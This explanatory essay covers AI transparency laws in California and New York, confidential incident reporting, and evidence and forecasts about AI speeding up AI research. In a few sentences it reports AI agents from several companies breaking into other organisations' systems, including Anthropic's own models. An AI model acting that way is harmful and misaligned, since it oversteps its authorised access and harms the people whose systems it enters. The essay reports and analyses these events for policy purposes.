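The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, found in 2026 that disclosure was becoming less public. The state laws require companies to publish the safety frameworks and release reports that they used to publish by choice. But the laws also created confidential channels for reporting internal use and incidents, the subjects outsiders know least about.

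California's legislature justified keeping the reports secret by finding that their release could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed flaw or a monitoring system. Companies may also be more open with officials than with the public, and may look harder for problems if they won't have to publish what they find.

This justification applies only for a limited time. Unlike the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, however, SB 53 sets no date after which an incident report becomes public, even if the company has fixed everything that went wrong. Publishing reports after about 90 days, with redactions, would answer most of the security objection.

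The best argument for publication is that OpenAI's public admission in July 2026 led Anthropic to find break-ins by its own models. If OpenAI had filed only a confidential report in California, officials could have shared it with other parts of government, but SB 53 gives them no express power to send it to Anthropic. They might have issued a general warning to developers if they had understood the report and acted quickly.

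How well private reporting works depends heavily on the officials who receive the reports. California gave the job to an agency better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. New York is creating a specialist office and will charge large developers for its costs. These developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts, or pay $1,000 for each day they are late, under New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The office may make more information public without a new law, because New York State Senate's *§ 1429. Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets it consider new reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident. Companies will almost certainly lobby over how the office uses this power.

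### Compliance so far

After nearly a year of SB 53, there is more evidence about its public duties than its confidential ones. Large developers publish frameworks and system cards, though most did so before the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with "High" hacking ability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Outsiders could make this accusation because the framework and the system card were public.

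Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February, when SB 53 was already in force, so it should at some point have sent the Office of Emergency Services a summary covering internal use in that period. The public can't find out whether it did, or whether the summary mentioned the model's hacking ability.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. They want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Their Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, *Trust but Verify*, is sympathetic to the law, and one of its writers has since joined the office that receives companies' reports.

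California has started to build a system for checking companies' claims. In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Companies still have some reason to pay for an audit, because it may reduce their legal liability. In an order of 18 September, Newsom also asked how the state could require outside evaluators inside AI companies and independent checks of the companies' frameworks.

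The first official incident figures should come in the yearly report that California's emergency office must produce from 1 January 2027. The report will count only incidents that meet the law's definition, so it could list none for 2026, even though AI agents from at least four companies broke into other organisations' systems that year.

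## Estimating from outside what companies have not released

California and New York keep companies' summaries of internal use confidential, so people outside government who want to know about unreleased models have to estimate. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, has done this more openly than most, and it publishes dated forecasts that anyone can check later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified to the Senate in September 2026, founded it after leaving OpenAI.

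### The prediction that the first AGI would be secret

In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo argued that whichever company built the first AGI would by default keep it secret for months, because it could gain more by using the AI to develop its successors than by selling it, and because an announcement would alert rivals and regulators. He estimated that the company would announce a capability three to nine months after achieving it. He considered this secrecy dangerous because few scientists would be able to notice if the AI was misaligned, and a handful of people would have sole use of a very powerful tool.

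His group published a detailed scenario, AI 2027, the same month. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents in the scenario greatly speed up AI research during 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The US government "wakes up" in early 2027, perhaps after seeing what AI can do in cyberwarfare, and China steals the leading American model around the same time.

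The scenario correctly predicted that AI hacking ability would get the government's attention, but its date was roughly nine months too late. The Treasury secretary warned bank chiefs about Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April 2026. There is no public evidence that China has stolen a leading model, but the scenario's date for the theft has not yet arrived.

Nobody can judge the main prediction until someone builds AGI, but the estimate of three to nine months can be compared with what companies have done so far. It fits OpenAI's older models well, since Buck put the secrecy around o1 at ten months and the wait for GPT-4 at seven. But it is a poor match for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview after 42 days of internal use and GPT-5.6 reached the public at least six weeks after insiders had it.

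Anthropic's later models fit the estimate better. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, that finished training between July and October. The public learned of them on 5 November, 97 to 127 days after Model 2 finished training in July, although staff would have needed some of that time to find out what it could do.

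Anthropic's conduct also fits the argument for secrecy less well because, while the company kept those models to itself, its chief executive announced that AI was speeding up its research, and it let outsiders measure the speedup.

### Forecasts that moved later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast dates several times. Its December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) gives 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It also quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, as saying that many people had lengthened their forecasts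 as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was.

The dates began to move earlier again in spring 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding more than a year earlier. The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

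| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | Early 2028, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Spring 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
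| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The milestones differ, so the rows don't form a single series. Still, a group that moves a date by years in each direction within 12 months is very uncertain, and its next update could move the date earlier or later.

### The report behind the November forecast

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as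 fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives the same result:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either the model or the new measurement could be wrong. METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. If 1.4 is closer to the truth, the formula gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.3.

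Lifland and colleagues kept their model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This procedure is shaky because it relies on the most extreme runs of a model whose forecast had just missed. The group therefore also tried simpler methods, most of which extend a recent trend in a straight line or a curve, and these gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods use data from the same company.

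One of those methods relies on employees' estimates of their own productivity. In METR's informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier staff survey, the one behind Anthropic's February risk report, was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence.

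A 12-fold gain for each person and a doubling for the company could still both be true. By Amdahl's law, the company's research would go twice as fast if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest alone:

1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

Much of the extra work may also be worth little. In the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa about Anthropic's code output, someone pointed out that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

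The public can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of the evidence for the 80%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This argument is serious, since a rival who copied Anthropic's methods would add to the danger METR described. But it may not cover everything Anthropic removed, and only people who have seen the removed passages can tell.

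### What outsiders can watch

Anyone without METR's access has to rely on indirect signs, and each of them can mislead.

System cards and risk reports are the most detailed sources, but companies choose the wording. Anthropic has promised stronger security and closer internal monitoring by the time its AI makes two years of progress possible in one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might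 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence was defensible, but it would have led a reader to think the threshold was further off than Anthropic privately thought.

Tests of released models miss whatever the company is using now. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) relied only on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and found that even those were becoming harder to measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading untenable.

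Google's release dates made it look stalled. It launched a frontier model in February 2026, missed its own June deadline for the next one and sold a lighter model in the meantime, while analysts wondered whether it was still among the leaders. The Blaze's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026) recalls that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the company would be at the frontier when Gemini 4 came out. Gemini 4 Argon went to selected security teams at the end of September and to paying subscribers in October, but in August an outsider had no way to tell whether Pichai's confidence was justified.

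Companies find it hard to hide orders for chips and electricity, because suppliers report sales and data centres need permits and grid connections. Outsiders can use these orders to estimate how much computing power a company will have, but not whether it will go to research or to customers. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so outsiders tracking these orders would have missed it.

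Job advertisements would have been little better. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring might have started the acceleration but couldn't account for how long it lasted. Advertisements are also ambiguous. A company whose AI does most of the programming might want fewer engineers, or more because each one now achieves so much.

Revenue is another public sign. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Some of this acceleration occurs because Anthropic, which has been growing tenfold a year, is becoming a larger share of the total, while OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold. If Anthropic started with 10% of their combined revenue and kept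 growing tenfold while OpenAI grew 3.5-fold, the total would grow 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, even though neither company had sped up.

Research results are harder to dismiss. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof, written for the proof-checking program Lean, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A proof like this shows the minimum the AI can do, and no company can fake it. But a company picks which results to publish and when, and doesn't usually list the problems its AI failed to solve. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, so success there may be weak evidence of how well the AI does work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

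### Google's index and other figures companies choose to publish

Google published an unusually direct measurement in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration" as its first finding on automated research. The evidence included an internal index of Gemini's progress built on 92 tests. According to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), the index had risen by 0.118 points a month since 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in the rate was not statistically significant. Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

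A nonsignificant result leaves the question open, especially with only about half a year of data. Google's 30% equals the bottom of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic. The index is therefore compatible with either no acceleration at Google or a modest one. Google's conclusion also relied on a survey of just 12 senior staff.

The report's other figures are mixed. AI wrote more than 75% of the code that Google DeepMind put into use, but people still had to correct about 88% of changes. The share of changes handed entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Argon solved only about half of an internal set of research tasks. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said in a recorded conversation that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement and would be a couple of models ahead of Argon by the time the video came out. His remark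 does not necessarily contradict the report, since AI can help build its successor without speeding up the whole process. But the report described Argon, and by Brin's account Google would soon have better models.

In November, OpenAI published how its models' *perplexity* had improved over the years and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI suggested using it to monitor the pace of AI. It would be a useful common measure for pretraining, but it would miss gains from later training, and scores would be comparable only if companies tested on the same text.

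### How much a lead can hide

A lead measured in weeks says nothing about how much better the hidden model is. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the model for Anthropic's own version, allows a rough conversion. Open-weight models' average lag of four months behind the best closed ones goes with an average gap of eight points, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the points by the months gives two points a month. The progress hidden by a lead is then

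hidden points = points gained per month × months of lead

At two points a month, a six-week lead amounts to roughly three points of unreleased progress, and a nine-month lead amounts to 18. If progress doubles to four points a month, the same leads amount to about six and 36 points.

The rate of two points a month is doubtful. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, a rise of about one point a month. The two methods disagree because the average gap in months and the average gap in points measure different things, and because closed models improve in jumps. The scores of successive closed models measure more directly how fast the frontier moved in that period, so the first column below is probably closer to the truth for those months.

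| Company's lead | At 1 point a month | At 2 points a month | At 4 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Four months | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Nine months | 9 | 18 | 36 |

For scale, eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, and 18 points separate the November 2024 version of GPT-4o from o3, the successor to o1. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5 runs from 155.4 to 165.8, so a lead of three points would be hard to detect.

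The calculation assumes that progress is steady, that unreleased models improve at the same pace as released ones and that a one-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. It also assumes that the index measures what matters. A general score can rise by a few points while one dangerous ability improves sharply, as Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits did.

Even with these doubts, if the pace of progress doubles, the same delay in disclosure hides twice as much progress. A company that took six weeks to announce each model in 2025 would then have to announce within three weeks to keep the public equally well informed. None of the reporting deadlines in the state laws adjusts for this.

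### What different groups expect

In March 2025, a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that 76% of the researchers it surveyed thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People often cited the survey as proof that most experts saw no AGI coming soon, though its question was about methods rather than dates. The survey also predates AI agents breaking into real companies, METR measuring a doubling of progress at Anthropic, and AI proving the Riemann hypothesis.

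Not all experts have moved to short forecasts since then. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published the views of a panel alongside those of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests.

| Group | Asked or published in 2026 | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | August | 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 |
| US adults | August | 39% expect the same |
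| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May | Median of 2050 for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| The institute's superforecasters | April–May | Median of 2047 for the same |
| Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in a Gladstone AI report | October | Full recursive self-improvement within 3–12 months |
| AI Futures Project | November | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

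Much of the difference between 2027 and 2050 comes from differences in the questions. The institute's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and its dates assume it will be reached this century. AI could take over AI research years before it outperformed nearly all lawyers and managers. The AI Futures Project thinks AI would do the second soon after the first, as its forecast of 35–65% before 2028 shows. The panel also answered before most of the year's important evidence existed, so its next survey will be more informative.

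Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, so they would expect a long delay even if the forecasts about research are right. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

The writer Ramez Naam disputes the short forecasts more directly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that extrapolating *time horizons* from benchmarks greatly exaggerates what AI does in practice. A time horizon, a common measure of progress, is the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI completes with a given reliability. He writes that the length of real tasks AI handled inside OpenAI at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would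 predict. Benchmarks favour tasks that are tidier than real research and that a program can mark as right or wrong.

This is the best sceptical argument of the year, because it uses data from inside the companies against a forecast about them. It doesn't refute METR, which limited its estimate to well-specified tasks. But if Naam is right, progress on such tasks may not carry over to judging which experiments to run, and the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 depends on it doing so.

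### Private information or different judgement

METR's stay at Anthropic gave outsiders access to insiders' data, so it came close to an experiment on why people disagree. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. After 11 weeks, METR's conclusions largely matched McCandlish's. Eli Lifland then moved his median date for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of a report whose best evidence he couldn't read. Private information therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement about the next year or two. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also absorb their outlook, but that would hardly change the benchmark scores.

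thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, objects that people should have changed their minds earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying in public that their research was accelerating. On this view outsiders had the information but didn't believe it. They had some excuse, because the companies had not shown their evidence and critics often dismissed such statements as marketing. A statement that costs a company nothing is weaker evidence than the same statement from someone who has checked.

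People who share the same facts still disagree. thezvi read the same report as the AI Futures Project and puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the project thinks it more likely than not. The larger disagreement is between those who expect AI to transform work within a few years and those who expect it to take decades. They disagree mostly about how quickly AI's skill at research would spread to everything else. Access to Anthropic's servers would not settle that, because nobody at Anthropic has seen that spread happen.

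More published data could narrow the disagreement between Naam and the forecasters. Naam writes that he used little data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. So the strongest evidence for rapid acceleration comes from Anthropic, while the strongest evidence against it comes from OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic published how long its models can work on real internal tasks, both sides could test their claims against data from the company where progress appears to be fastest.
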